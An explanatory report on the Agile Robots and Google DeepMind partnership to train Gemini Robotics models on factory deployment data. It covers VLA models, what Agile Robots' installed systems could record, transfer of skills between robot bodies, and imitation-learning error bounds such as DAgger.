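# Factory deployment data as training input in the Agile Robots and Google DeepMind partnership

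## What did Agile Robots and Google DeepMind agree to do?

Agile Robots, a Munich robot maker, and Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI research laboratory, announced a research partnership on 24 March 2026. Agile Robots' machines would run DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models in industry, and the two companies would use data from that work to improve the models. Gemini Robotics is a family of AI models for controlling robots. The main one takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs the robot's movements.

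Agile Robots (2026) described the plan in half a sentence, saying the teams will improve performance "via robot deployment, data collection, model training and iteration". In other words, they will put robots to work, record what happens, train the model on the recordings, install the new version and repeat. The companies call this cycle an "AI flywheel". A better model should let robots take on more kinds of work, which should produce more recordings for the next model. A plainer name for the cycle is a data loop, and the recordings are called deployment data. They include the robot's failures and the moments when a person has to step in. In March this was still a plan, and the companies reported no results.

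The companies want to begin with "high-value industrial use cases" in sectors where demand for adaptable automation is growing, including manufacturing tasks "where reliability and scale are critical". They did not name any specific tasks. Industry is a hard place to start, because a mistake that would be harmless in a laboratory can stop a production line.

Zhaopeng Chen, the founder and chief executive of Agile Robots, talked mostly about the market. He said the company had already installed over 20,000 "robotics solutions", that the big opportunity lay in "autonomous, intelligent production systems", and that the Gemini models would put Agile Robots at the front of a fast-growing business. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, talked about research, saying the partnership would help as DeepMind develops "more advanced AI models for the next generation of robots". Neither of them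 mentioned data, and the promise that data from real operations will improve the models appears in the unsigned part of the text.

Two days later, Chen returned to the subject, telling a trade publication that data from deployments plays an important role in improving the systems over time, within "agreed data governance and security standards" (Wessling and Demaitre, 2026, *Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid*). Chen also described the work as a series of development and deployment phases and expected to share updates as it progressed.

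### What the companies did not disclose

The gaps are large enough to matter for any judgement of the plan.

- Money. The companies gave no sum and did not say who pays whom. "Research partnership" suggests joint work more than a sale of licences, but somebody has to pay for the robots, for the people who supervise them and for the computing.
- Exclusivity. They mentioned none, and both have other partners. DeepMind works with the American robot makers Boston Dynamics and Apptronik, and in October 2026 Agile Robots unveiled a research humanoid with the chip company Nvidia, according to Gasgoo's *Agile Robots and NVIDIA Unveil Agile ONE SN Humanoid Robot for Research* (2026).
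- Sites. They named no customer, plant or country. They did not name a robot either. The headline in The Robot Report put the models on the company's humanoid, while the announcement refers only to Agile Robots' hardware and "other AI robotic solutions".
- Data volumes. There is no figure for hours of recording or for the number of robots that will record, and no word on whether the recordings will hold video, joint positions, contact forces or all of these.
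- Data rights. Chen's remark about governance implies that some terms exist. What they permit is unknown, and so is whether the factory owners, whose production lines the cameras would film, have agreed to anything.
- Targets. The companies set no success rate, no speed, no date and no number of robots. Without one of these an outsider has no way to tell, a year on, whether the flywheel is turning.

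This is normal for a corporate announcement of about one page, but it means that public sources support only a thin description of the deal. Most of what can be inferred about the method has to come from the two companies' other work and from published work on similar robots.

### The two companies

Founders from the German Aerospace Center started Agile Robots in 2018. By November 2025, the company reported revenue of 200 million euros, after doubling it year on year. Agile Robots (2025) listed a dexterous hand, several robot arms (the FR3, the Diana 7 and the Thor series), wheeled robots for carrying material around a plant, and AgileCore, a software platform that connects them.

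That breadth makes the figure of 20,000 hard to interpret. The company has not said what counts as a "solution", so the total could include both camera-equipped arms and vehicles that only shuttle pallets. It is also unclear how much of this installed base records data that a Gemini model could learn from.

Agile Robots launched its first humanoid, the Agile ONE, on 19 November 2025. The company designed it for gathering and transporting material, picking and placing parts, loading and unloading machines, using tools and fine handling. Its hands have sensors in the fingertips and force sensors in every joint. The company planned to start full production in early 2026 at a new facility in Bavaria.

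The launch also showed that Agile Robots had its own AI programme four months before the deal. The company said it had trained its model on "one of Europe's largest real-world industrial datasets", along with simulated data and data collected by people. It did not give the dataset's size or describe its contents. The control system has three layers, one for reasoning and task planning, one for rapid response and one for precise movement. DeepMind's models perform some of the same functions, and the companies have not explained which layers Gemini would replace or whether the two sets of models would run side by side.

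Google DeepMind makes Gemini, a general AI model that handles text, images, audio and video, and relies on hardware companies for robot bodies. Parada (2025) introduced the first robot models in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, explaining that Gemini's abilities had stayed largely in the digital realm. Google has since expanded its work in robotics. Intrinsic, a robotics software company, joined Google in early 2026 and works closely with DeepMind. In October, DeepMind announced a new robotics laboratory in the United States, as Europa Press' *Google DeepMind abrirá un nuevo laboratorio de robótica en EE.UU* (2026) reported.

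One type of robot, the Franka arm, already appears in both companies' catalogues. Agile Robots' portfolio includes the FR3, which belongs to a line of Franka arms that many academic laboratories use. The listing suggests, but does not prove, that Agile Robots owns the Franka business. DeepMind has worked with Franka arms from the start. In March 2025, Parada reported that the first model could control a two-armed platform with Franka arms. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes tests of the second version on a platform called the Franka Duo, for jobs such as tight packing.

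The overlap matters in practice because a model trained on one robot body, which roboticists call an embodiment, does not automatically work on another with different joints, hands or sensors. If Agile Robots has FR3 arms doing industrial work, recordings from them would come from a body close to the one DeepMind tests on. The Agile ONE has new hands and sensors, so its recordings would lack that similarity. The partners have not said which of the two robots they will start with.

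### How a vision-language-action model works

A conventional factory robot follows a program. An engineer moves the arm to a series of positions, stores them, and writes instructions that send the arm through them in order, with rules for when to close the gripper or wait for a signal. The part has to arrive where the program expects it, so the people who build the line add fixtures and feeders to hold it there, or a camera that measures how far it has shifted. Within those limits the robot is fast and very repeatable, but a new variant of the part, or a cable that curls differently each time, requires more engineering. Running the robot doesn't change its program, so a data loop only makes sense if somebody replaces the program with something that can learn.

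A vision-language-action model (VLA) is such a replacement, a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements without anyone storing a path. In one of DeepMind's demonstrations, a person asks Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik, to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. A VLA handles a request like this roughly as follows.

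1. The robot's cameras deliver images, and the system passes them to the network together with the instruction.
2. The network turns both into numbers and computes the next short stretch of movement, in the form of target values for the joints and fingers.
3. The robot's own motor controllers carry out that movement.
4. The cameras deliver new images and the cycle starts again, many times in the course of one task.

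The movements depend on the latest images, so they change when the scene changes, for example when someone shifts the bin. Parada gave this as one of the main advantages of the first model, because it keeps working when an object slips from the gripper or a person moves something. The drawback is that engineers cannot check a VLA's behaviour line by line, as they can with a list of stored positions. They have to run it many times and count the failures.

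The ability comes from two rounds of learning. In the first, Gemini 2.0 learned from text and images, including what a watering can looks like and what "bottom shelf" means. DeepMind built the original Gemini Robotics on that model and added physical actions as a new kind of output, so the network started with what Gemini had learned but had not yet learned to move an arm.

That knowledge comes largely from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task. People usually make them by teleoperation, driving the robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images and the person's command at each moment. Training a network to reproduce those commands is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, each recorded moment supplies an observation o and an action a, and each recording comes with an instruction l. The network assigns a probability π(a | o, l) to each possible action.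 Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to maximize the sum of log π(a | o, l) over all the recorded moments, so that the network assigns high probability to the commands the person gave. Roboticists call the finished rule π a policy.

Plain imitation copies good and bad examples alike, so recordings of a robot fumbling a part need further treatment before they are useful. The policy also does not change while the robot works. Someone has to collect the recordings, train a new version and install it on the factory floor, and this is the work involved when the companies write that data "improves the models".

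For the first Gemini Robotics model, the demonstrations came mainly from ALOHA 2, a two-armed research platform. The mix has since widened. Version 2 learned from human teleoperation, video examples and simulation, according to a press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*. The same report added that AI models cannot yet perform a wide range of complex tasks without specific training for them. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's current product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, which says the models can complete a variety of tasks they weren't trained on. Both can be true if the untrained tasks are the easier ones. Putting an unfamiliar toy in a box is much easier for a robot than seating a connector in a housing with a millimetre to spare, and the second is closer to what factories pay for. If that reading is right, the need for specific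 training on harder tasks is DeepMind's best reason to want factory recordings.

### Which model gets better?

DeepMind trains a base model, which learns from many tasks and robots, and then adapts it to each job instead of training a new network from scratch. This adaptation, called fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller set of recordings from one task or one robot. For Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a compact VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, Parada reported that a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples are enough to adapt the model to a new two-armed robot. Getting a Gemini model to move Agile Robots' arms should therefore not take much data. The figure of 200 does not apply to the separate problem of getting the model to move them correctly all day on a real production line.

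The announcement says that data from operations will improve "the models" but doesn't specify which ones. Automation World's *Google DeepMind and Agile Robotics Combine Robotics Platforms* (2026) took it to mean DeepMind's models, which is the natural reading, since the announcement names no others. That reading still allows two different arrangements. DeepMind could train its base model on the factory recordings, which would benefit every later user of Gemini Robotics, including Agile Robots' competitors. Or the partners could use the recordings to fine-tune a copy for Agile Robots' machines, and only those machines would benefit. The difference would presumably matter to a manufacturer deciding whether to allow cameras on its line, and to Agile Robots, which advertises its own industrial dataset.

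Alongside the VLA, DeepMind offers an embodied reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, which interprets a scene and plans the steps but leaves the movements to a VLA or another controller. Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, published when the first versions of the two models came out, explains that the reasoning model recognises objects, works out their size and position, predicts the path and grip for picking them up, and can write code to carry out the action. In version 2, it takes a person's request, breaks it into steps, calls on the VLA for each one and tracks progress until the task is done. On a packing line, for example, the reasoning model might register that a crate is full and that an empty one has to come next, while the VLA does the lifting. The VLA would learn from the fine detail of movement in a factory recording, while the reasoning model would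 learn from the order of events and from what went wrong.

### From trusted tester to partner

Agile Robots had access to DeepMind's robot models a year before the partnership, but only to the one for reasoning. When DeepMind released the first pair of models on 12 March 2025, it gave the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, to a group of "trusted testers" that included Agile Robots, Boston Dynamics and two other robot companies. Its announced partner for the VLA was Apptronik, with which it planned to build the next generation of humanoids. Later in 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* showed developers work by several testers, including Agile Robots. The March 2026 deal therefore seems to move Agile Robots from testing a planner to letting a model control its robots' arms, though the announcement refers to the Gemini Robotics models as a group and does not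 say which of them Agile Robots will run.

Version 1.5 followed on 25 September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that motions learned on one robot carried over to another without a separate specialised model for each. This is the most relevant advance here because the flywheel depends on something like it. Without such transfer, recordings from an Agile Robots arm would help only that arm, and DeepMind's existing ALOHA 2 demonstrations would do little for an Agile Robots humanoid.

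Boston Dynamics, whose majority shareholder is Hyundai Motor Group, followed on 5 January 2026 with an agreement to put DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models on its Atlas humanoid for industrial tasks, starting in the car industry. As with the Agile Robots deal, Boston Dynamics (2026) described a joint research effort and gave no financial terms. But it did not mention data from working robots, and emphasised developing new VLAs for a complicated body. DeepMind did not mention such data when it announced the Apptronik partnership either. Of the three partnerships, only the one with Agile Robots was announced with operational data as the main source of improvement. The obvious explanation is the company's installed base of robots, though it is still unclear what those robots can record.

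DeepMind released version 2 on 30 July 2026, four months into the partnership. The new VLA could control a whole humanoid, including its legs, while earlier versions could control only the upper body at a table. Anyone could use the reasoning model through Google's developer tools, while the VLAs went to early-access partners. The post ends with thanks to the Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots teams "for their support", but doesn't specify what the support was. It describes Apollo 2, the Franka Duo and three smaller platforms at work, but not the Agile ONE.

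In the autumn, Agile Robots and Google DeepMind made separate announcements. Agile Robots and Nvidia presented the Agile ONE SN in Berlin in October. It uses Nvidia's Isaac GR00T platform, a set of tools for developing humanoids, and comes with a complete software stack for researchers. Chen told Reuters that Agile Robots plans to make 1,000 to 2,000 compact humanoids in 2027 through the Nvidia partnership, according to TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026). Those machines are for research, so they would not produce much factory data, but the partnership shows that Agile Robots is not relying on Gemini alone for its humanoids.

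DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, described it as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety. Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, reported that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and ran proof-of-concept trials in which it packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz. Companies can join a waiting list to test the models.

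Chen expected to share updates, but neither company appears to have published a joint result since March. The July line of thanks is still the clearest public evidence of the work.

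## How much of the data from Agile Robots' installed systems could train a Gemini model?

Probably very little of the data Agile Robots' installed systems have recorded so far could train a Gemini model. A vision-language-action model learns from camera images paired with the movements a robot made in response to them, and an ordinary programmed robot doesn't need to save either. The useful recordings will have to come from robots that start running Gemini models, or from older equipment fitted with cameras. How much useful data these sources could produce depends on what Agile Robots has installed and on whether a model can apply what it learned on one robot to another.

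### What counts as a "robotics solution"?

Nobody outside the company can say how many of Agile Robots' 20,000 installed systems are robots with arms. Demaitre (2025), in *Agile Robots launches Agile ONE industrial humanoid*, gave the figure as more than 20,000 "systems". The following February, Agile Robots used the same total for "robotic solutions", mostly in the car and consumer electronics industries, in its press release *Agile ONE powers up Europe’s largest AI factory* (2026). When the Gemini deal was announced in March, the number was still "over 20,000". The company is growing, so a count that didn't change for four months is probably a round figure for publicity, and it comes with no breakdown by product.

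Of Agile Robots' products, the arms are closest to what DeepMind needs. *Built to perform, built to last*, the company's product overview, describes the Diana 7 as a force-controlled arm with torque sensors in all seven axes. These sensors measure the twisting load on each joint, and software can combine their readings to estimate how hard the gripper is pressing on a part. The trade fair "all about automation" lists the Diana 7 as already in use in the car and electronics industries. The Yu 5 also has a torque sensor in every axis, according to another trade fair, Advanced Manufacturing Madrid. The Thor arms come in four sizes, for loads of 3 to 20 kilograms. None of these descriptions mentions a camera. Engineers normally choose an industrial arm's camera separately for each job, so two otherwise identical Diana 7s may differ in what they can record.

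Demaitre also reported that Agile Robots bought Franka Emika, the maker of the Franka arms, in 2023. Agile Robots therefore owns the line of arms on which DeepMind tests its models. The purchase also adds another uncertainty to the total, because many Franka arms are in university laboratories. If Agile Robots counts them, the 20,000 includes arms that have never been used on a production line.

Some of the products have no arm, including the iw.hub, a self-driving carrier for loads of up to a tonne made by idealworks, one of the companies in the Agile Robots group. BMW's plants have more than 850 of these vehicles, according to the investment research firm Sacra. A cloud service manages the fleet, so the vehicles already have the network connection that a data loop requires, but driving a pallet across a hall teaches a model almost nothing about handling a part.

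The company also supplies equipment for complete production cells, each of which combines a robot with its gripper, fixtures, part feeders, safety equipment and controller for one job. Agile Robots advertises its AgileCore software as a way to connect such components and to detect and remove defective parts. Detecting defects usually takes a camera, so some cells probably save pictures already. But inspection pictures show the part before or after the job, and training a VLA requires images of the work in progress.

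The Agile ONE humanoid has the richest sensors in the range, with cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) as well as force and touch sensors in its hands. It had reached series production by November 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbewertung*. But Agile Robots was already citing 20,000 installed systems when it launched the humanoid, before production began, so that figure cannot include any humanoids.

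An installed system can supply training data only if it has an arm, a camera with a view of the work and a way to send the recordings out. Agile Robots has not published how many of its systems have each of these. If half have an arm, a fifth of those have a suitable camera and half of those are online, then 1,000 of the 20,000 systems could supply data. These fractions are guesses, and the real number could be several times higher or close to zero, but it is very unlikely to be anywhere near 20,000.

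### What a training record has to contain

Google DeepMind's model card for its compact vision-language-action (VLA) model, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists three inputs: text, images and proprioception (the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles). The model outputs a series of actions, expressed as numbers. A useful recording therefore needs all four kinds of data, aligned in time, and a note of how the attempt ended, so that engineers can tell good attempts from bad ones.

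Suppose a robot takes eight seconds to push an electrical connector into a plastic housing. The table compares a training record of one such attempt with the log that a conventional programmed cell might keep. The values are invented and practice varies between plants, but the difference in the kind of data recorded is typical.

| | Training record for a VLA | Log of a programmed cell |
|---|---|---|
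| Instruction | "Push the grey connector into the housing until it clicks" | Program 14 |
| Images | 240, from three cameras at ten frames a second | None, or one inspection picture |
| Joint positions | Seven angles, 80 times | Not saved |
| Forces | Seven joint torques, 80 times | Peak insertion force of 41 newtons |
| Actions | Seven target angles and a gripper width, 80 times | Not saved, since the path is in the program |
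| Outcome | Seated on the second try, after the connector slipped at 4.2 seconds | OK |
| Other details | Robot type, gripper, camera positions, software version | Serial number, time, cycle time |

Engineers could fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column years later. They can write a one-sentence instruction for each program and, if the plant has kept the program, run it again to recover the path. But they cannot recover the images, and without them almost nothing is left to serve as the observation o in the training rule set out earlier. Old logs are therefore nearly useless as training data for a VLA, although they might still help the partners choose which jobs to attempt, since they show where cells stop most often and how long a cycle takes.

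Force data is another mismatch. Agile Robots' arms sense torque unusually well, and when a connector goes in, the gripper often hides the hole from the camera, so much of the information comes from contact forces. Yet DeepMind doesn't list force among the inputs of On-Device 2, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), a technical report on an earlier version, lists only text and images. Both models trained on "robot sensor" data, which could include torque, so it is unclear whether they can take force as an input. If they can't, the torque readings would help only indirectly, for example by marking when the connector clicked.

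### Could Agile Robots add cameras to existing cells?

An installed cell could be retrofitted to record training data with fairly modest hardware. It would need a camera over the work and probably another on the wrist, steady lighting, a connection to the controller's stream of joint readings, and storage. The system would also have to match each result from the test station at the end of the line to the right attempt, which it could do by serial number. Three cameras recording ten frames a second, at 50 kilobytes per image, would produce about 5.4 gigabytes an hour. An ordinary computer beside the line can hold several days of that data.

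Synchronizing the camera and controller clocks is harder. An arm moving at 250 millimetres a second covers 25 millimetres in a tenth of a second, so if the camera's clock runs a tenth of a second behind the controller's, the images show the gripper 25 millimetres from the position given by the joint readings. That makes the recording misleading for a connector with a millimetre of clearance. The largest cost is probably the engineers' time and the production lost while they work on the line. The customer also has to want the work done.

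Even after a perfect retrofit, the recorded movements would have too little variety. Suppose a cell records 10,000 insertions a week. The fixture holds the housing in the same place every time and the program sends the arm along the same path, so the actions barely change, and the 10,000 recordings contain about as much information on how to move as one. A network trained on them could predict every command from the arm's position alone, so it would learn to ignore the cameras.

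Recordings would be more useful from cells where a camera measures how far a part has shifted and the program corrects the robot's path, because the movement then depends on what the camera sees. But these corrections are usually simple, and they stop when the part lies outside the range the engineers planned for.

Recordings from repetitive cells could be more useful for DeepMind's embodied reasoning model, which plans steps and tracks progress. Part of its work is success detection, or judging from images and an instruction whether a task is done. According to the Gemini Robotics Team, success detection is useful for filtering training data and evaluating policies as well as for running a robot. In the team's tests of long tasks, the best system failed 22% of the time, and ending a step too early or too late accounted for 4 percentage points of that. A cell with a camera and a test station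 would supply thousands of images, each paired with a reliable test result, so nobody would have to label them by hand. However, a well-run cell rarely fails, so nearly all the results would be passes.

### Robots that start out with a Gemini model

A robot running a Gemini VLA avoids most of these difficulties. The model already receives images, an instruction and joint readings, and it already produces actions, so recording an attempt mostly means saving the model's inputs and outputs. The actions also depend on the images, because the model generates them from its inputs. Only the outcome has to be recorded separately, by a test station or a person.

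The partnership had no such robots to announce in March 2026, and neither company has given a number since. Even a small fleet could produce many recordings. A robot that makes one attempt every 30 seconds for 16 hours a day makes 1,920 attempts a day, and 100 robots would make 192,000. But the recordings would lack variety, because each robot might repeat one job for months.

The announcement's wording also suggests that the data would come from new robots. Agile Robots tied the flywheel to "jointly training, deploying and testing robotic solutions". The figure of 20,000 appears separately, in Chen's quotation about the company's record, and the companies never claimed that those systems would supply data. The installed base may matter less as a source of data than as a list of customers who already trust the supplier and might accept a new kind of robot. The first site could also be Agile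 Robots' own factory, which, according to Demaitre, the company named at the launch of the Agile ONE as an example of where the humanoid would first work.

### The data Agile Robots already has

Agile Robots says on its humanoid's product page, *The next evolution in Physical AI*, that it trains its own models on industrial data from the production floor, large simulated datasets, and teleoperation and human data from its "data farms". In the industry, a data farm is generally a site where staff spend all day recording tasks, either by operating robots remotely or by doing the tasks themselves on camera. Agile Robots does not give the number of farms, staff or hours.

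Chen described the mix to Demaitre as a "data pyramid", with teleoperation and field data at the base, simulated data in the middle, and data from videos and images at the top. Chen may have meant that the base matters most, rather than that it is the largest layer. It would be surprising if Agile Robots had more recordings from real robots than data from simulation or video, because real recordings are by far the most expensive of the three to make.

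Nobody can check the claim that the dataset is one of the largest in Europe, because its size has not been published in hours, attempts, tasks or robots, and there is no public ranking to compare it with. Accounts of its contents differ. The company spoke of data collected by people, while heise online's *Munich robotics company Agile Robots showcases its first humanoid robot* describes human-annotated data, meaning recordings that people have labelled. If heise online is right, at least some of the data should include the instructions and outcomes that factory logs lack.

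"Industrial data from the production floor" is the most interesting item for the partnership and the vaguest. It could mean video of human workers, recordings of teleoperated robots doing real jobs, or joint readings from pre-programmed robot arms, which differ enormously in their value to a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

One piece of evidence suggests that the installed systems are not supplying much data. Christa (2026), in *Wo hierzulande Roboter Roboter bauen*, visited the Munich headquarters, a site called the Robot Academy and the factory in Fürstenfeldbruck in September, and concluded that training data is the main bottleneck, ahead of the AI models. That shortage would be surprising if the company were receiving usable recordings from even a tenth of 20,000 systems. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the company might still lack the right kinds of data, such as examples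 of new tasks.

It is also unclear whether Agile Robots would share its data with DeepMind. In November 2025, Chen told Demaitre that models have to be "self-trained". In February, the company became one of the first customers of a new industrial computing centre in Munich, built by Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia, where it planned to train its own foundation model. According to heise online, the centre has about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, and can generate data for simulations. Rory Sexton, a senior vice president at Agile Robots, suggested that customers who collect good data could train their own AI agents. The same recording could therefore be used to train DeepMind's model, Agile Robots' or the factory's, and the terms that decide this are not public.

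### Does data from one robot help another?

Data from Agile Robots' installed systems could train a Gemini model to a useful extent, though the published tests involve easier jobs than most factory work. Training on this data is difficult because a recording of one robot's movements is a list of numbers that apply only to that robot. Seven joint angles that put a Franka gripper on a drawer handle would send a humanoid's arm somewhere else, or not match its joints at all. The model has to learn what the two robots' movements have in common.

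Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration that pooled recordings from many kinds of robot, showed that a model can benefit from training on the combined data. But the Gemini Robotics Team noted that there were few cases of a robot performing a skill that only a different robot had practised.

With Gemini Robotics 1.5, the team tried to make data from different robots useful to a single model, through a method it calls motion transfer. The report describes the method only in outline, as a new model architecture and training recipe that align the different robots and extract what they share. It gives no equations, so other laboratories cannot reproduce the method from the description. The experiments are easier to assess. The team used recordings of thousands of tasks from three robots, the two-armed ALOHA, a two-armed Franka and Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. For each robot, it compared a model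 trained only on that robot's data with two models trained on data from all three, one with motion transfer and one without. It ran the models in turn on the same physical robot, so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper would affect them equally. Pooling the data generally improved performance, and motion transfer increased the gain.

A harder test used 28 tasks for which the robot had no examples of its own.

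| Robot under test | Source of the examples | Tasks | The robot's own data | Effect of data from other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Franka | 10, such as hanging a belt on a wall hook | Large amount | Little from pooling alone, more with motion transfer |
| Franka | ALOHA and Apollo | 11, such as opening a drawer | Moderate amount | Pooling helped, and motion transfer added to it |
| Apollo | ALOHA | 7, such as pushing a door to the side | Scarce | Largest gain from pooling, less from motion transfer |

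Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly on these tasks, and the version with motion transfer did significantly better. This is encouraging for the Agile ONE, a new robot with few recordings of its own, because data from other robots helped most in such cases. But the team suspects that motion transfer added less on Apollo because a humanoid differs so much from a pair of arms, and the same would presumably apply to the Agile ONE, which is also a humanoid.

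The team's main measure was a progress score that gives partial credit, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would to a factory manager. A robot told to hang a belt on a hook earned 0.2 for grasping the belt, 0.8 for moving towards the hook, 0.9 for trying to hang the belt and 1.0 only for succeeding. On a production line, an attempt that scored 0.9 would be a failure. The team also reported success rates, and the robots completed some of the transferred tasks.

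The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. The transfer tests included unplugging a USB cable and a power cable, but not plugging one in, which is harder and more relevant to factory work. Five of the 11 tasks for the Franka consisted of putting an object into a white bag. The team also tested precise assembly on the Franka, including fitting belts and a chain on a standard board from the US standards agency NIST, but the Franka had its own training data for those tasks, and the team tested them only in the form used in training. So there is good evidence that broad movements such as reaching, hanging and pulling transfer between robots, but no comparable evidence for the precise final movement of inserting a part.

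Additional training on the new robot can fill some of the gap. Google DeepMind (2025) took a model trained only on ALOHA robots and adapted it to a pair of FR3 arms, which Agile Robots sells. The adapted model could fold a dress and carry out industrial belt assembly. This is the closest published match between DeepMind's models and Agile Robots' hardware.

The earlier figure of fewer than 200 examples suggests that version 2 needed less data for such adaptation. According to the model card, success on the SO101, a low-cost arm, rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the team added hours of data per task, while the previous version reached only 6.7%. On a robot from the company Dexmate, it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%, against 33.3% for the previous version. That is a large improvement in a year, but a robot that fails about one attempt in four is far from ready for a production line.

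DeepMind also says On-Device 2 has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training data and with robots that have many joints. The Agile ONE has 21 joints in each hand. The larger Gemini Robotics 2 seems better suited to it, since Parada described that model tying knots with a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 independent ways. Ciupek (2026) noted in *GTC in Berlin* that the humanoids leaving the Fürstenfeldbruck factory can come in different versions, so even recordings from two Agile ONEs might need some conversion before they could be used together.

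DeepMind has published no results for the Diana 7, the Yu 5 or the Thor series. Its tests centre on robots with two arms, while an industrial arm often works alone. A single arm ought to be simpler to control, but it cannot hold a housing still while it pushes the connector in, so a two-armed robot's method may not work for it. If the partners want recordings that help DeepMind's existing models soon, a pair of FR3 arms is the safest place to start, and the humanoid is the riskiest.

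## What does factory data contain that laboratory data lacks?

Factory data mainly adds problems that nobody planned. A laboratory recording shows a skilled person doing a chosen task with chosen objects. A production-line recording can also show the model's own mistakes, faults that occur once in thousands of cycles, parts that vary from batch to batch, and whether the result was good enough for the next step. Laboratories can reproduce a lot of this once someone has identified it. Laboratory tasks are also far more varied, so the case for factory data is less one-sided than the word "flywheel" suggests.

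### What DeepMind recorded in its laboratories

The fullest description of the training data is in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team's technical report on the first model. It reports that skilled operators remotely controlled a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots over 12 months and recorded thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering thousands of tasks that varied in length, difficulty and the objects involved. The trained model could do household and office jobs such as opening a glasses case, pouring pulses, unfastening a file folder and wrapping a wire around a pair of headphones. The team also trained it on web documents, code, images, audio and video, none of which contain robot actions.

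This dataset is large in total but has little data for each task. If "thousands" means between 1,000 and 10,000 for both hours and tasks, the average task got between six minutes and ten hours of recording. At 30 seconds an attempt, that is between 12 and 1,200 demonstrations. At the same pace, a factory robot doing one job for 16 hours a day would make more than 1,200 attempts on its first day.

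For version 1.5, the team added recordings from the two-armed Franka and the Apollo humanoid but did not say how many hours. Some of this data was closer to factory work. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes 44 test tasks for the Franka, 20 of which match the training data. Besides the assembly board mentioned earlier, the test scenes included a workbench with tools on hooks and a computer with power and network cables to plug in.

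DeepMind has since disclosed less. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) describes the training data only by type, as does Google DeepMind's card for the second version. Parada gave no amounts when introducing version 2 either. Both cards mention deduplication and quality filtering, but neither states whether the filtering removes failed attempts.

### The policy's own mistakes

Expert demonstrations contain few mistakes. Suppose a policy trained on them lowers a connector two millimetres to the left of its hole. The experts rarely missed by that much, so the policy has few examples of what to do next, and its next action may well make the error worse. Roboticists call the difference between the situations in training and those in use distribution shift. Here the policy causes the shift itself by moving the arm to places where the experts rarely went.

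Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound, so that the limit on the damage grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated the result and offered a remedy. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (failed). Let ε be the policy's average chance of a wrong action per step, measured in the situations that the expert's demonstrations passed through. Then

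J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a task, π is the trained policy and π\* is the expert.

A policy reaches this limit if all of its error falls on the first step and it never recovers from a bad start. An average error of ε over T steps adds up to Tε, so the policy fails all T steps with probability Tε, and the expected number of failed steps is Tε × T. For a task of 200 steps with ε = 0.001, that means a 20% chance of failing all 200 steps, which adds 40 failed steps on average. If the errors are spread evenly over the task, they add only about 20, because a late mistake has fewer remaining steps to affect.

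The limit can be much lower if ε measures errors in the situations the policy itself gets into. The added cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the same numbers give 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 instead of 40. That value of u is fairly realistic for a connector that lands beside the hole, since an expert would lift it and try again, but too low for a bent pin, which ruins the part whatever the expert does next. In the worst case, u equals T and the limit is 40 again.

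These are upper bounds on how much worse than the expert a policy can do. A real policy with these values might do almost as well as the expert after either kind of training. The comparison also makes the second bound look better than it should, because the two values of ε measure different things. A policy will usually err more often in the awkward situations it creates than in those from the demonstrations.

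Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to train a policy on the situations the policy itself encounters.

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task while a computer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those situations.
4. The engineers add these pairs to the existing data, train a new policy on everything and return to step 2.

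DAgger's guarantee is uTε plus a constant that doesn't grow with T, provided the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

A factory data loop closely resembles DAgger, except that the step of labeling the robot's situations with correct actions doesn't happen by itself. A robot that fumbles a connector records the situation but not the right action, so somebody has to add it. A person who takes over the robot supplies the right actions for as long as they are in control, which makes a minute of intervention much more useful for training than a minute of ordinary running. Some training methods can also learn from uncorrected failures.

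Researchers can also use DAgger in a laboratory by running their own policy, watching it fail and correcting it. DeepMind already runs its policies on hundreds of test tasks. Laboratory data can therefore include the policy's own mistakes, which demonstrations lack.

### Is the compounding as bad as the bound suggests?

The T² limit may not be inherent to plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces the limit partly to a training rule that only counts how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. With the log-probability rule given earlier for plain imitation, the limit grows only in proportion to T, and training on the policy's own situations can't improve on that without further assumptions. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitation worse.

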